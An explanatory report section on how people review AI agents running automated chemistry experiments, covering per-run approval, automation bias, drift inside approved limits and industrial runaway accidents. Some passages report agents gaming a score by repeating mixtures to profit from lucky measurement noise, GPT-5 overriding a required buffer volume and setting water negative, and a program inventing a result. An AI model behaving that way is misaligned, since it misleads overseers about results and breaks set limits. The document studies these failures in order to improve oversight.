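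Approving every run would probably not have prevented the detour below 20 per cent ethanol. Each of the eight mixtures was harmless and possible to make, so a reviewer would have had no reason to refuse it. The clue was a single 180° in the table of past results, and only someone who knew that the program had made up that number would have understood it. A single review before the first run of how the program handled failures would have been more useful than eight approvals. Working in small steps did help, because the breaks gave the operator and the agent a chance to look back and repair the program while the campaign was still short.

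The backlight problem shows another weakness of approving every run. The experimentalist traced the failed measurements to the backlight but didn't tell the agent during the campaign, so the agent continued without that information. An approval screen with only "yes" and "no" options has no place to report it. A field for noting any changes on the bench might be more useful than the approval itself.

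Frequent review can also lead people to react to noise. RAISE measured one mixture three times and got 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°, a spread slightly wider than the target window. A reviewer who rejects the next proposal because the last result was 2° worse may be reacting only to this variation. To guard against this, the Liverpool researchers made most of the mixtures in their first six rounds in triplicate, which used much of their budget.

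### What reviewers overlook

Reviewers also miss things when they have all the information they need. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (*AutoLabs*, 2025) tested a system that turns a chemist's description of an experiment into step-by-step instructions for a liquid-handling robot. They wrote correct instructions for five experiments, from simple calibration samples to a timed synthesis on two plates, and scored the system's versions against them. One score measured whether the instructions included the right steps, and the other measured whether each vial received the right amounts.

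The study compared three levels of human involvement. In the first, no human took part, and a script answered every question from the system by telling it to use its best judgment. In the second, three data scientists and software engineers answered the questions but were told not to correct mistakes. In the third, an engineer who knew the robot well answered questions and corrected any errors they noticed.

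The expert improved both scores in most of the experiments, but the non-experts did not. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the system wrote more accurate instructions alone than when non-experts answered its questions, apparently because their answers were vague or ambiguous. The non-experts weren't allowed to object to anything, so this doesn't quite test non-expert approval. Still, it is a reason not to add a person to the loop merely to have one there, since a junior colleague who has to answer an agent's questions on the night shift may make the run worse.

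In one experiment, the expert didn't notice that the system had left out essential stirring commands. In another, the expert missed that the system had failed to assign the caps and stirring rates to the correct plates. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to overlook when a person is concentrating on the chemicals. They recommend that experts oversee the design while software checks the procedural details.

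Only one expert took part, the models (GPT-4o and o3-mini) are old, and each set of instructions was a single task with no results coming back. The expert worked on only a handful of protocols, came to each one fresh, and was told to make them as accurate as possible. A chemist approving the 90th run of a campaign works under worse conditions and could easily miss details at a higher rate.

Psychologists have studied both of the likely reasons. One is a decline in vigilance over time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. In a simulated flying task described by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid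 missed events that the aid did not flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

Mackworth's result applies only partly here. His volunteers watched without a break for faint, rare signals, whereas a chemist who approves one run an hour has time to recover between approvals. The result applies better to someone working through 96 wells in one sitting. Automation bias seems the greater danger for a laboratory, because an agent is usually right, gives a fluent reason for each choice, and asks the reviewer to agree with a decision it has already made.

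Perplexity and Anthropic warn that people can approve prompts without reading them, and experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more. This evidence doesn't settle whether chemists would also stop reading prompts. A chemist sees far fewer prompts than a programmer and has more to lose from a bad approval, which is a reason to read each one.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 95 of an agent's 100 proposals are sound, a perfect reviewer accepts 95, only five fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, a laboratory could occasionally add faulty proposals to the queue, with the hardware blocked from running them, and count how many are rejected.

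### Runs that finish at night

Even an attentive reviewer can approve runs only during working hours. Suppose a run takes one hour and the campaign needs 50 runs, each of which depends on the result of the one before. One person approves them from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and spends ten minutes reviewing each proposal.

With a single approval at 9:10 on Monday, the 50 runs finish at 11:10 on Wednesday. If the reviewer approves each run separately, each takes 70 minutes, so only seven can start in a day. The seventh finishes at 17:10, ten minutes after the reviewer leaves, and the equipment sits idle until morning. At that rate, with a weekend in the middle, the 50th run finishes at 10:10 on Wednesday of the following week. The campaign takes nine days, and the equipment is in use for about 23 per cent of that time.

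Most of the delay comes from runs waiting while the reviewer is away. Approving every run adds almost exactly a week to the campaign, though the reading takes just over eight hours in total. Halving the reading time to five minutes per run allows eight runs a day but saves only one day. A second reviewer in a distant time zone would save far more, if they knew the chemistry.

A mixed arrangement recovers most of the lost time. The reviewer approves each run during the day and, before leaving, approves a block of 15 runs for the night, which the agent chooses within a narrower set of conditions. That makes 22 runs a day, and the campaign finishes at 16:00 on the first Wednesday, about five hours later than with no further approvals. The Toronto screen's unattended stretch of more than eight hours shows that an agent can keep an instrument busy overnight, but the broken-off night on RoboChem-Flex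 shows that an overnight block can also stop early, leaving the instrument idle until somebody arrives.

Approvals are rarely the only cause of delay. In that flow-chemistry campaign, for example, the robot was busy for 34 of the 128 hours. A single stop to prepare the hardware took 45 hours, and nights accounted for most of the rest. A laboratory that needs a technician to refill the vials each morning may gain little from an agent that can run overnight.

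Waiting for approval can also change the chemistry. The Liverpool group replaced its stock solutions every four days, or sooner if they ran out. On that schedule, a campaign of just over two days could use one set of solutions throughout, while a nine-day campaign would need at least two replacements. Each replacement could introduce a difference between early and late runs unrelated to the conditions the agent chose, so approving each run can make the results a little harder to compare.

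### Twelve increases of 5 per cent

A reviewer who is present, alert and expert can still approve a series of runs that they would have refused as a whole. In the imaginary reaction with an allowed concentration of 0.05 to 0.50 moles per litre, the agent might start at 0.20. The yield improves slightly, so the agent proposes 0.21, an increase of 5 per cent. The reviewer sees a small, sensible change from the last run and approves it, and the same thing happens eleven more times.

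After twelve increases of 5 per cent, the concentration is 0.20 × 1.05¹², or about 0.36 moles per litre, which is 80 per cent above the starting point. If the same fraction of the reactant reacts each time, each litre of the mixture also gives off about 80 per cent more heat. No run broke a limit, and the reviewer never saw a change larger than 5 per cent. If the agent had proposed going from 0.20 to 0.36 in one step, the reviewer might well have asked about cooling first.

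A laboratory could address this by showing the reviewer each proposal alongside all the earlier runs instead of only the last one. The screen could plot the concentration of every run, mark the starting point and the limit, and show that the proposal is 5 per cent above the previous run and 80 per cent above the first. The trend would then be hard to miss, and the reviewer would know more than somebody who approved the whole range on the first day. A similar plot of platinum stock by round in Liverpool would have shown the drop from 1.25 mL back to 0.5 mL as soon as the model proposed it.

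The reply works best when one variable moves steadily. The Liverpool search had 25 ingredients, and a reviewer can't watch 25 plots with equal care every hour. Bayesian optimization also makes exploratory runs that jump elsewhere, and these can hide a steady climb. A plot can only include what somebody has recorded, so the position of the backlight in the contact-angle campaign wouldn't have been on it.

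A reviewer who has accepted eleven increases of 5 per cent will also find it awkward to refuse a twelfth that looks just like the others. It helps to choose the stopping point before the series begins, for example by requiring a fresh decision whenever a setting has moved more than 25 per cent from the last value that someone examined properly. In the example, that rule would stop the agent at the fifth increase, which would take the concentration to nearly 28 per cent above the start. The reviewer would then judge the whole rise to about 0.26 at once, instead of five increases that each seemed too small to matter.

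## How can a run inside the approved limits be one that reviewers did not foresee?

The climb from 0.20 to 0.36 moles per litre stayed inside the approved range at every step, but a plot of the concentrations the laboratory already records would show it. Other kinds of drift inside the limits are harder to see. Two settings that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The equipment or materials can change while the settings stay the same. Waste and wear can build up over many acceptable runs, and an agent can improve its score without improving the chemistry. In each case, the work stays within the limits but reaches a state that the reviewers did not consider.

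The known faults in automated laboratories are mostly small. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container stops the work and alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed. There appears to be no published report of an injury or serious accident in a campaign run by an agent. That is only mildly reassuring, because such campaigns are new and mostly use small quantities. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* warns that there is too little data on hazards in academic laboratories to understand those hazards fully. The serious accidents described below happened in chemical plants run by people.

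### Two safe settings, one unsafe pair

Suppose a reaction gives off 150 kilojoules of heat per mole of starting material. If the cooling failed, all that heat would stay in the mixture and warm it by

ΔT = (heat of reaction × concentration) / (density × heat capacity).

Chemical engineers call ΔT the adiabatic temperature rise. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* describes it as a common measure of how severe a runaway could be. If each litre of the mixture takes 1.7 kilojoules to warm by one degree, ΔT is about 88 °C for every mole per litre. The worst-case temperature is the starting temperature T plus ΔT. In this example it has to stay below 180 °C, because the product starts to decompose at that temperature, which would release more heat.

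The approved limits are 20 to 100 °C and 0.1 to 1.2 moles per litre, and the chemists normally work at 50 °C and 0.5 moles per litre.

| Starting temperature | Concentration (moles per litre) | Temperature rise | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 0.5 | 44 °C | 94 °C |
| 100 °C | 0.5 | 44 °C | 144 °C |
| 50 °C | 1.2 | 106 °C | 156 °C |
| 100 °C | 1.2 | 106 °C | 206 °C |

A reviewer who checks each setting's maximum while holding the other setting at its usual value will find both maximums acceptable. Only the last row, where both settings are raised together, is unsafe, and checking one setting at a time misses it.

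The unsafe conditions fill a triangle in the hottest, most concentrated corner of the box, about 4 per cent of its area. A reviewer who checked 20 conditions picked at random would miss the triangle about 41 per cent of the time. But if the yield rises with both temperature and concentration, it is highest in that corner, and an optimizer that works well will go there.

Optimizers also visit the edges of a range because the usual scores reward uncertainty, not just high predicted yield. The surrogate's predictions are uncertain at an edge because it has data on only one side. *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization* (2018) explains that a few runs resolve this uncertainty when there are one or two settings, but that many settings have far more edge to explore. Its remedy is to reject points on the edges. *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian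 optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (2017) changes the surrogate so that fewer runs go to the boundary. Both methods aim to save runs, and neither would do much for safety here, because the yield peaks in the corner and conditions just inside it are almost as hot.

With many settings, most conditions inside the approved limits are close to a limit in at least one setting. If "close" means in the lowest or highest 5 per cent of a setting's range, a random condition avoids those outer parts in one setting with probability 0.9, and in all d settings with probability 0.9^d. The share of conditions close to at least one limit is therefore 1 − 0.9^d, which is 27 per cent for three settings, 52 per cent for seven and 93 per cent for 25.

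In a large search, few runs have every setting somewhere in the middle of its range, although reviewers tend to picture a typical run that way. Checking the corners instead, where every setting is at its minimum or maximum, soon becomes impractical, because seven ranges have 128 corners and 25 have more than 33 million. RoboChem-Flex had seven settings and the Liverpool catalyst search had 25 ingredients, although neither search space was simply a set of independent ranges. Every Liverpool mixture left at least 15 ingredients at zero, which is the edge of their range, so an edge isn't a hazard in itself.

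Lists of permitted chemicals have the same weakness. In February 2017, a PhD student at the University of Bristol accidentally made triacetone triperoxide, a powerful explosive, during a routine experiment. *When Experiments Go Wrong* (Nitsche, 2017) reports that the emergency services destroyed it in a controlled explosion and nobody was hurt. The compound can form from acetone and hydrogen peroxide, two ordinary chemicals that could both be on an approved list. A chemist could check all 300 pairs from a list of 25 ingredients in an afternoon, but there are also 2,300 sets of three to check.

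### A batch 12 per cent larger

In January 2006 a combination of modest changes destroyed the Synthron paint-additive plant in Morganton, North Carolina. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) describes how the superintendent enlarged the recipe because a customer had ordered 12 per cent more than a standard batch would produce. The process normally added the monomer (the reactive ingredient) in two stages, but almost all of the extra monomer went into the first. The plant was also short of one solvent, so the managers made up half the shortfall with another that boiled at a higher temperature and ran the batch with slightly less solvent in total.

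The first stage normally used only part of the monomer, so the extra 12 per cent overall put 45 per cent more in the reactor at the start. The monomer was also 27 per cent more concentrated, and the mixture boiled almost 5 °C higher. Together these changes raised the maximum heat output to at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe. The condenser could not remove that much heat, and solvent vapour escaped into the building and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14.

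Managers planned this batch, and the plant chemist, when asked about the solvents, estimated that their boiling point would rise by about 1 °C. None of them worked out what the extra monomer would do. The case shows that people can review a single run and still miss how changes combine, because they look at one change at a time. It isn't strictly a case of drift inside the limits, since Synthron had no documented safe operating limits.

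Under per-run approval, a reviewer would probably catch the 206 °C run if the screen showed that temperature beside the 180 °C limit. If the screen showed only "100 °C, 1.2 moles per litre", the reviewer would have to calculate the 206 °C from two values that are both on the approved list.

A joint limit applies the calculation to every run. The approval could require T + 88c to stay below 160 °C, where c is the concentration in moles per litre, which leaves a margin of 20 °C. This removes about 14 per cent of the box. To get the same margin by lowering only the maximum concentration, the laboratory would have to cut it from 1.2 to 0.68 moles per litre. That would remove 47 per cent of the box, even though most of the removed region is safe.

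Optimizers can work with such limits. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (2022) extended two existing programs to respect any known constraint, including ones where the permitted value of one setting depends on another, and tested them in simulated searches. Some optimizers learn safety limits from their results, but a hazard that chemists can already calculate should be written into the approval before the first run.

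Someone still has to know the values that go into the formula. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a common screening test heats a few milligrams of material to find where it decomposes. HSE also says that a worst case should include failures of equipment, instruments and utilities. The formula above covers a loss of cooling, but not a pump that delivers twice the intended amount.

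### The same settings on another day

A joint limit applies to the temperature and concentration the software requested, which may differ from those in the vessel. Chen and colleagues list instrument drift, ageing reagents and changes in the surroundings among the problems that quickly spoil a method that assumes fixed conditions. These problems do not change the requested settings.

Evaporation alone can take a run past the thermal limit. If a stock solution stands uncapped overnight and loses a tenth of its volume as solvent, whatever is dissolved in it becomes 11 per cent more concentrated. A run requested at 74 °C and 1.2 moles per litre should have a worst case of just under 180 °C, but at the real concentration of 1.33 moles per litre the worst case is about 192 °C. With the 20 °C margin in place, the hottest run permitted at a requested 1.2 moles per litre would start at 54 °C and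 reach about 172 °C, still below decomposition.

A pipetting robot can also deliver different volumes from tips given the same command. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot with eight pipette tips and a trough too narrow for all eight. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips and left the eighth outside the trough, dry. The wet tips then added about 4.9 microlitres (41 per cent) more than the dry one, because a film of liquid clung to their inner walls. When tip 1 was left dry instead of tip 8, tip 1 added less. The requested volumes were the same for all eight tips, so a reviewer reading them would not have foreseen the difference.

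In Toronto, nothing on the approval card could guarantee that the needle would draw any sample. Two wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers, although both injections were within the approved limits.

The same written procedure can also give a different result in another lab or with a new batch of reagents. *From computational high-throughput screenings to the lab* lists equipment, reagent suppliers, product batches and how people handle the materials among the causes. It cites a comparison of 211 published measurements of carbon dioxide uptake in 27 porous materials, in which only a few were reproducible and 20 per cent were outliers. Some of that variation must come from the measurements themselves, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a new reagent batch.

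Sensors cause a similar problem because the software gets a temperature reading only from where the probe is. Berkeley Lab's list of safety incidents includes an analytical microwave that caught fire because someone used the temperature probe from an earlier model. The shifted backlight in the contact-angle campaign caused no such harm, but it also changed the measurement without changing any setting.

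### A bigger vessel

The size of the vessel matters because heat leaves through the walls. If a chemist moves a reaction from 1 millilitre to 100 in a vessel of the same shape, the wall area per millilitre falls by 78 per cent. The worst-case temperature in the formula stays the same, since it assumes that no heat escapes, but the larger mixture is much more likely to approach it. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, this can happen suddenly because the rate of cooling rises linearly as a mixture warms, whereas the rate of heating rises exponentially. A small loss of cooling can therefore be enough for the heating to exceed the cooling.

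The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* describes how the Morton International plant in Paterson, New Jersey, moved production of a yellow fuel dye from 1,000-gallon kettles to 2,000-gallon ones in 1996 and made the batch about 9 per cent larger. This left 10 per cent less heat-transfer area per gallon. Five of 25 batches overshot their temperature limits before the change, and three of six did afterwards. With so few batches, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the figures suggest but don't prove that the new kettles were harder to control.

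The next batch exploded in April 1998 and injured nine people. The Board blames the first runaway mainly on a hot start, steam left on too long and cooling water turned on too late, so the kettle was at most part of the cause. The normal process ran at 150 to 153 °C and the dye began to decompose at 195 °C, which left limited room for error.

Run-by-run paperwork can also miss patterns across batches, as Morton's records show. Operators initialled each step on a sheet for every batch and wrote down the earlier overshoots, but managers never investigated them, and nobody was responsible for comparing batches. The chart recorder did not record temperatures above 150 °C, where the normal process began its final stage, although a digital display still showed them.

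A larger batch also contributed to a runaway reaction at Grimsby, England, in January 1992. According to the IChemE summary, a 10 per cent increase in batch size, made long before the accident, had slightly raised the temperature at the end of the reaction. During the runaway, the temperature exceeded the sensor's range, so operators lost their early warning.

Approving every run does little to catch changes like these, because the proposal looks the same as one that worked last week. The reviewer will notice the change only if they have been at the bench or someone has told them.

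Better limits would describe the circumstances of a run as well as its settings. An approval could specify the reagent lot, the vessel, the volume and the latest calibration, and set a maximum age for each stock solution. The vial form that a technician signs on RoboChem-Flex could also record when each solution was prepared. The laboratory would then need a rule for whether and how to amend the approval when one of these facts changes.

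Reference runs can catch changes that nobody thought to list. The laboratory picks one condition and repeats it, for example after every ten runs. If that condition usually yields 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 3, a result of 48 is four standard deviations low, and the campaign should pause. About a tenth of all runs would then be reference runs. Even so, a real fall of three or four points would look like ordinary scatter, and up to ten runs could use a bad stock solution before the next reference run.

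### Waste, wear and bad data

Some hazards grow with each run, even if every run is identical and works as planned. Suppose each run leaves 2 grams of an unstable by-product in the waste bottle, and the laboratory allows no more than 20 grams per bottle. In the 50-run campaign with one approval at 9:10 on Monday, the eleventh run would put the bottle over that limit at 20:10 that evening, with nobody there. By Wednesday the bottle would hold 100 grams. A limit of 2 grams per run would not prevent this, because no single run exceeds it.

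The contents of the waste can matter as much as the amount. One permitted run might use bleach and another an acid, and their leftovers would release chlorine gas if they mixed in the waste bottle. Checking each recipe separately would not reveal this danger, because neither contains both chemicals. It would also miss the problems that can arise when the robot makes an intermediate in one run and stores it for later, since the intermediate can decompose or pile up on the shelf.

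In August 2008, a reaction ran away in a residue treater, a waste vessel at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. The vessel exploded and flew about 50 feet, killing two operators, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2009). The article describes the immediate runaway rather than a build-up over many batches, but the accident is still a reason for an approval to cover the waste equipment as well as the reactor.

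Wear played a clearer part at Synthron. Over 30 years, rust, scale and sediment had collected on the water side of the condenser that cooled the reactor, probably cutting its capacity by at least 25 per cent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone had ever inspected or cleaned that side. It concluded that a clean condenser together with automatic emergency cooling would probably have prevented the explosion. The larger batch was therefore more dangerous in 2006 than it would have been with a new condenser. A reviewer could not have learned this from any single batch, because each one did very little damage.

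*Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes keeping a continuous history of each instrument, separate from the records of particular samples and decisions. It tries to reconstruct such a history from several years of files from an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine probe. The history includes the calibration and the condition of the probe, which a record of one campaign would usually leave out. A laboratory could keep the same kind of history for a chromatography column or a pump, so that a new campaign doesn't start by assuming the equipment is fresh.

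A mobile robot can also leave hazards in the room. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of robots that carry chemicals between stations, points out that laser rangefinders and force sensors may not detect a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill. If a vial has broken, the next run can still be within the approved limits even though the robot has to cross broken glass. *Chemist Eye* (2025) warns that such robots might keep working during a fire unless someone shuts them down.

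Bad data accumulates as well. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring pipetting robots, notes that a run can fail without producing an error. Its result then enters the model and influences every later suggestion, as the invented 180° did in the contact-angle campaign. If nobody finds the failure for 20 runs, it may waste much more than the reagents used in the failed run.

A reviewer who sees only the next proposal will probably approve the eleventh run, because it adds the same 2 grams as the first, even though it brings the total to 22 grams and the limit is 20. Per-run approval would work much better if the screen showed the total and the limit, but software that tracks both could refuse the run itself.

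Cumulative caps deal with the waste directly by limiting the total in a container. They can also limit the number of injections on a column or the hours since a pump's last service. Only a person who has emptied or serviced the item can reset the count. Before approving a block of 15 overnight runs, the laboratory should add the whole block to the current total. Here that would add 30 grams, which is too much even for an empty bottle. A campaign's run budget is already a kind of cumulative cap, but it doesn't measure what each run leaves behind. It also resets to zero for the next campaign, even if nobody has emptied the waste bottle.

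### Looking for a lucky measurement

The other kinds of drift can happen under any method of choosing runs, including a fixed list. An agent can also drift by pursuing its score in a way the reviewers didn't intend. In a harmless example from *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix food colouring.

The robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, and a plate reader measured how strongly the mixture absorbed light at three wavelengths. The aim was to match the absorbances of a target mixture. The team made three targets and ran two campaigns on each, one with Bayesian optimization and one with an agent based on Claude Opus 5. Every campaign lasted 48 runs, or about four hours, without human intervention. The agent received the dyes and absorbances only as x and y, so it couldn't use prior knowledge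 about colour. A mixture counted as a match if its absorbances were within the plate reader's stated measurement error of the target's.

| Target | Optimizer's first match (run) | Agent's first match (run) | Agent's best result (run) | Agent's runs after its best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | None in 48 | 11 | 15 | 33 |

The agent found a match sooner on all three targets. With most of its budget left, it concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise. In all three campaigns it repeated nearly identical mixtures to try to get a better score from favourable noise. On the third target it also wrote a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses many random trials, to work out how best to exploit lucky measurements. The attempt did not reduce the error. Across the three campaigns, 85 of the agent's 144 runs came after its best result.

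This behaviour was reasonable given the task, because Qin and colleagues judged a campaign by its best single measurement, and repeating a reaction tends to raise that score. Suppose a reaction has a true yield of 60 per cent and its measurements have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. One measurement will give 60 per cent on average, but the best of 20 will give about 65.6. An agent that repeats this reaction 20 times will usually report a higher yield than one that finds a reaction with a true yield of 62 per cent and measures it once.

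The agent also could not finish early. It only had tools for running code and proposing the next mixture, and it had to propose 48 mixtures. The Bayesian optimizer's proposals were also concentrated in a narrow region late in its campaigns, although it had no plan to profit from noise. Some of the agent's repeats may have been useful, because it checked several times for measurement drift, which repeated mixtures help detect. With food colouring, the only loss was some robot time. In a campaign that uses a scarce enzyme, repeating mixtures to profit from noise would waste the enzyme and give the laboratory an exaggerated result.

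Each run took about 4.5 minutes, so a person approving every run would have noticed the repetition within an hour or so. Deciding whether to refuse would have been harder, because chemists also repeat experiments for good reasons, as the Liverpool researchers did when they made mixtures in triplicate. A useful repeat has the same recipe as one run in the hope of a lucky result. Qin and colleagues saved the agent's reasons, which would help a reviewer tell the two apart if the reviewer read them and they were accurate.

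It is simpler to remove the reward, which the approval can do by defining a condition's score as the average of all its valid runs. After 20 repeats of the reaction above, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of that average being within about 1.3 points of 60, and a single lucky reading would hardly move it. The rule has to treat mixtures that differ by less than the robot's pipetting error as the same condition. Otherwise an agent could add 0.1 microlitres of water each time and get a new score. The rule also has to define a valid run in advance, because discarding poor results would bring the problem back.

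If the agent measured most conditions only once, the winner's score is probably partly luck, and averaging doesn't fully correct it. Fresh repeats of the winner at the end, like those in Liverpool, correct this, but they have to include the step that varies. In Toronto the agent injected a few wells more than once, but each condition had only one well, so the repeat injections could test only the instrument's consistency, not the reaction's.

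A rule that ended each colour campaign at the agent's first match would have avoided 100 of the 144 runs, or about seven and a half hours on the robot. But a first match can be luck, so a sensible rule might require three fresh repeats of the matching mixture and end the campaign if their average also matches.

The score had another weakness that repeats would not have revealed. Mixtures can absorb the same amount of light at the three measured wavelengths and differ at others. On the second target, the optimizer and the agent each found a match according to the plate reader, but their mixtures were visibly different colours. Anyone who looked at the two plates would have known that at least one mixture did not match the target's colour. Checking only the winner at a fourth wavelength, kept out of the agent's score, could reveal such a mismatch without anyone looking at the plates.

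## What happens when the limits change during a campaign?

Limits can also change during a campaign. The injection budget in Toronto rose about 20 minutes after approval, and the RoboChem-Flex operator dropped the greenness goal after 20 valid results. Those campaigns lasted days at most. In a campaign of several months, people learn enough to replace much of what they first approved, and the best recipe at the end may fall outside the original limits.

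The largest published example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs a robotic laboratory for remote users. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes how GPT-5 searched for six months for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells.

### Six rounds with GPT-5

Cell-free protein synthesis makes protein with lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria. The mixture also needs energy sources, salts, DNA that encodes the protein, and other ingredients. GPT-5 chose recipes to make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, along with standards and controls.

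Software checked every plate against a schema, the rules people had written for a valid design. The schema set the layout, controls, number of copies and permitted volumes, and allowed only reagents in stock. Because some designs failed these checks, the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many plates as they needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that ran the robots, so GPT-5 could fill in a plate but could not change how the robots handled it.

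The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and gave 27 per cent more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues calculated the $698 from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, in which Olsen and colleagues screened 58 ingredients in 1,231 combinations. Both prices are for reactions that Smith's team ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, whereas GPT-5 searched for recipes mainly on plates.

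The paper reports 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes in its results section, but more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in its discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also gives the larger totals. Neither document explains the difference. The plates listed for each round add up to 480, but the recipes add up to only 28,008. The larger totals may include test plates outside the six rounds, but that is a guess. A campaign approval with a plate budget would have needed to define which plates counted.

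Smith and colleagues number the rounds from 0 to 5. Much more changed between them than the recipes.

| When | What changed | Who decided, as far as the paper tells |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | Weaker stocks of three reagents, a different maltodextrin, more alkaline tyrosine | The team, after GPT-5's notes pointed out scattered results |
| Before rounds 2 and 3 | New reagents | GPT-5 proposed and ranked them; the team chose what to buy |
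| After round 2 | New DNA template, better lysate | The team |
| Round 3 | Internet access, a computer, analysis software, Olsen's paper, more data from each plate | The team |
| Round 3 | No more scoring of designs by a second language model | The team |
| Round 5 | Scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric by human experts | The team |
| After a faulty plate | A stricter volume check in the schema | The team |

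The paper mostly uses "we", so readers can't tell which people approved each change or whether anyone reviewed the changes together. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, gave a little more detail to Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. She said that people set the objective and the experimental guardrails at the start, and that the big improvement came after they "took the gloves off" by giving GPT-5 the literature, the internet and better materials all at once.

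Some of the changes clearly helped. Before the team changed the stocks, four copies of the same recipe sometimes varied by more than 40 per cent of their average. Afterwards, the typical figure for a plate was 17 per cent. All six of the best recipes contain potassium phosphate, which the team added at GPT-5's request, so the laboratory could not have made any of them with its original list of reagents.

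However, GPT-5's ranking was a poor guide to which reagents would matter. It put polyphosphate with a helper enzyme first. It ranked potassium phosphate 15th and left out nicotinamide, though both are in all six recipes. From round 3, GPT-5 had access to Olsen's recipe, which contains both reagents, so the final recipes don't show how good its own suggestions were. The only test the paper mentions for a proposed reagent is whether the team could buy it.

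Nobody can say which of the changes before round 3 produced the jump in performance, because they were all introduced at once. Buntz reports that Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the old record, told *Nature* that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. Running a few plates of old recipes with the new DNA and lysate would have separated the effect of the materials from that of the model's new tools. The cause matters to a reviewer who has to decide whether the next campaign's agent needs internet access, though it may not matter much to a company that wants cheap protein.

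### New reagents in a full well

Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres. The standard buffer, DNA and lysate took up nine, which left 11 for everything GPT-5 chose. This volume stayed the same when the list of reagents grew. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that the model tried to fit in as many of the new reagents as it could and set the amount of water to a negative number. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume than specified.

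The paper gives a different account of what is probably the same incident. GPT-5 overrode the required 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the total went over 20 microlitres. The team then tightened the schema to reject such plates.

In either version, changing one limit made another, unchanged limit harder to meet. The technicians also made their own amendment by accepting the larger volume. It seems to have done no harm, but it could have misled the search. If a well held 22 microlitres instead of 20, every ingredient would be 9 per cent more dilute than in the recipe, and GPT-5 would attribute the result to a mixture that nobody had made. Somebody has to record a decision like that with the result.

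A second faulty plate got through later. GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every recipe on the plate contained only glucose and ribose. The schema accepted the plate, and the wells made no protein. Two faulty plates out of 480 is a low rate, and little was lost. But the computer GPT-5 received in round 3 probably introduced this kind of mistake. It changed none of the chemical limits, and the checks on those limits missed the error.

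Some changes came from the laboratory's workload. The plan was to incubate each plate at 30 °C for 20 hours, but in busy periods this stretched to as much as 30 hours. Some plates had six hours with shaking instead, depending on which incubator was free. GPT-5 received the actual times only from round 3 onward, so it could not allow for them in earlier rounds.

### Growing and rebuilding a search space

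In the search for laser dyes, Möller and colleagues used a fixed rule to enlarge the search space. Each molecule has a core, two identical bridges and two identical caps. The agent began with 360 molecules and scored them on brightness, closeness to a target colour and a penalty for ambiguous structures. After 16 successful calculations, it picked out the molecules that no other molecule matched or beat on every score. It then added the fragments most similar to their caps, bridges and cores. The space grew to 2,592 molecules, including the original 360.

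Anyone who applies such a rule to the same results gets the same list, so a reviewer can approve the rule before the list exists. In this campaign, the operator decided when to expand. In a laboratory, a reviewer would also need to know how far the rule could expand the search. The full catalogue holds 42 caps, 68 bridges and 162 cores. A chemist could check those 272 fragments in a day or so, but the check would miss any hazard that appears only in the finished molecule.

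Another of the study's computational campaigns was a search for metal-organic frameworks that might separate xenon from krypton. These are porous crystals made of metal-containing nodes joined by organic links. The operator named nine topologies, or patterns for connecting the nodes. The agent's program dropped two because they need more than one kind of node, and printed an alert. The remaining seven topologies, 40 nodes and ten links gave 2,800 combinations. Only 420 of these could exist, because a node must have the right number of connections for its topology.

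Half of the first 30 evaluations tested impossible combinations, which the program scored as zero. The other 15 all used one topology, pcu. When the operator asked whether it made sense to continue, the agent offered three plans and recommended a new campaign with only valid combinations. The operator agreed. The rebuilt space held 109 frameworks, and all 50 new evaluations succeeded. The best score rose slightly, from 0.487 to 0.502.

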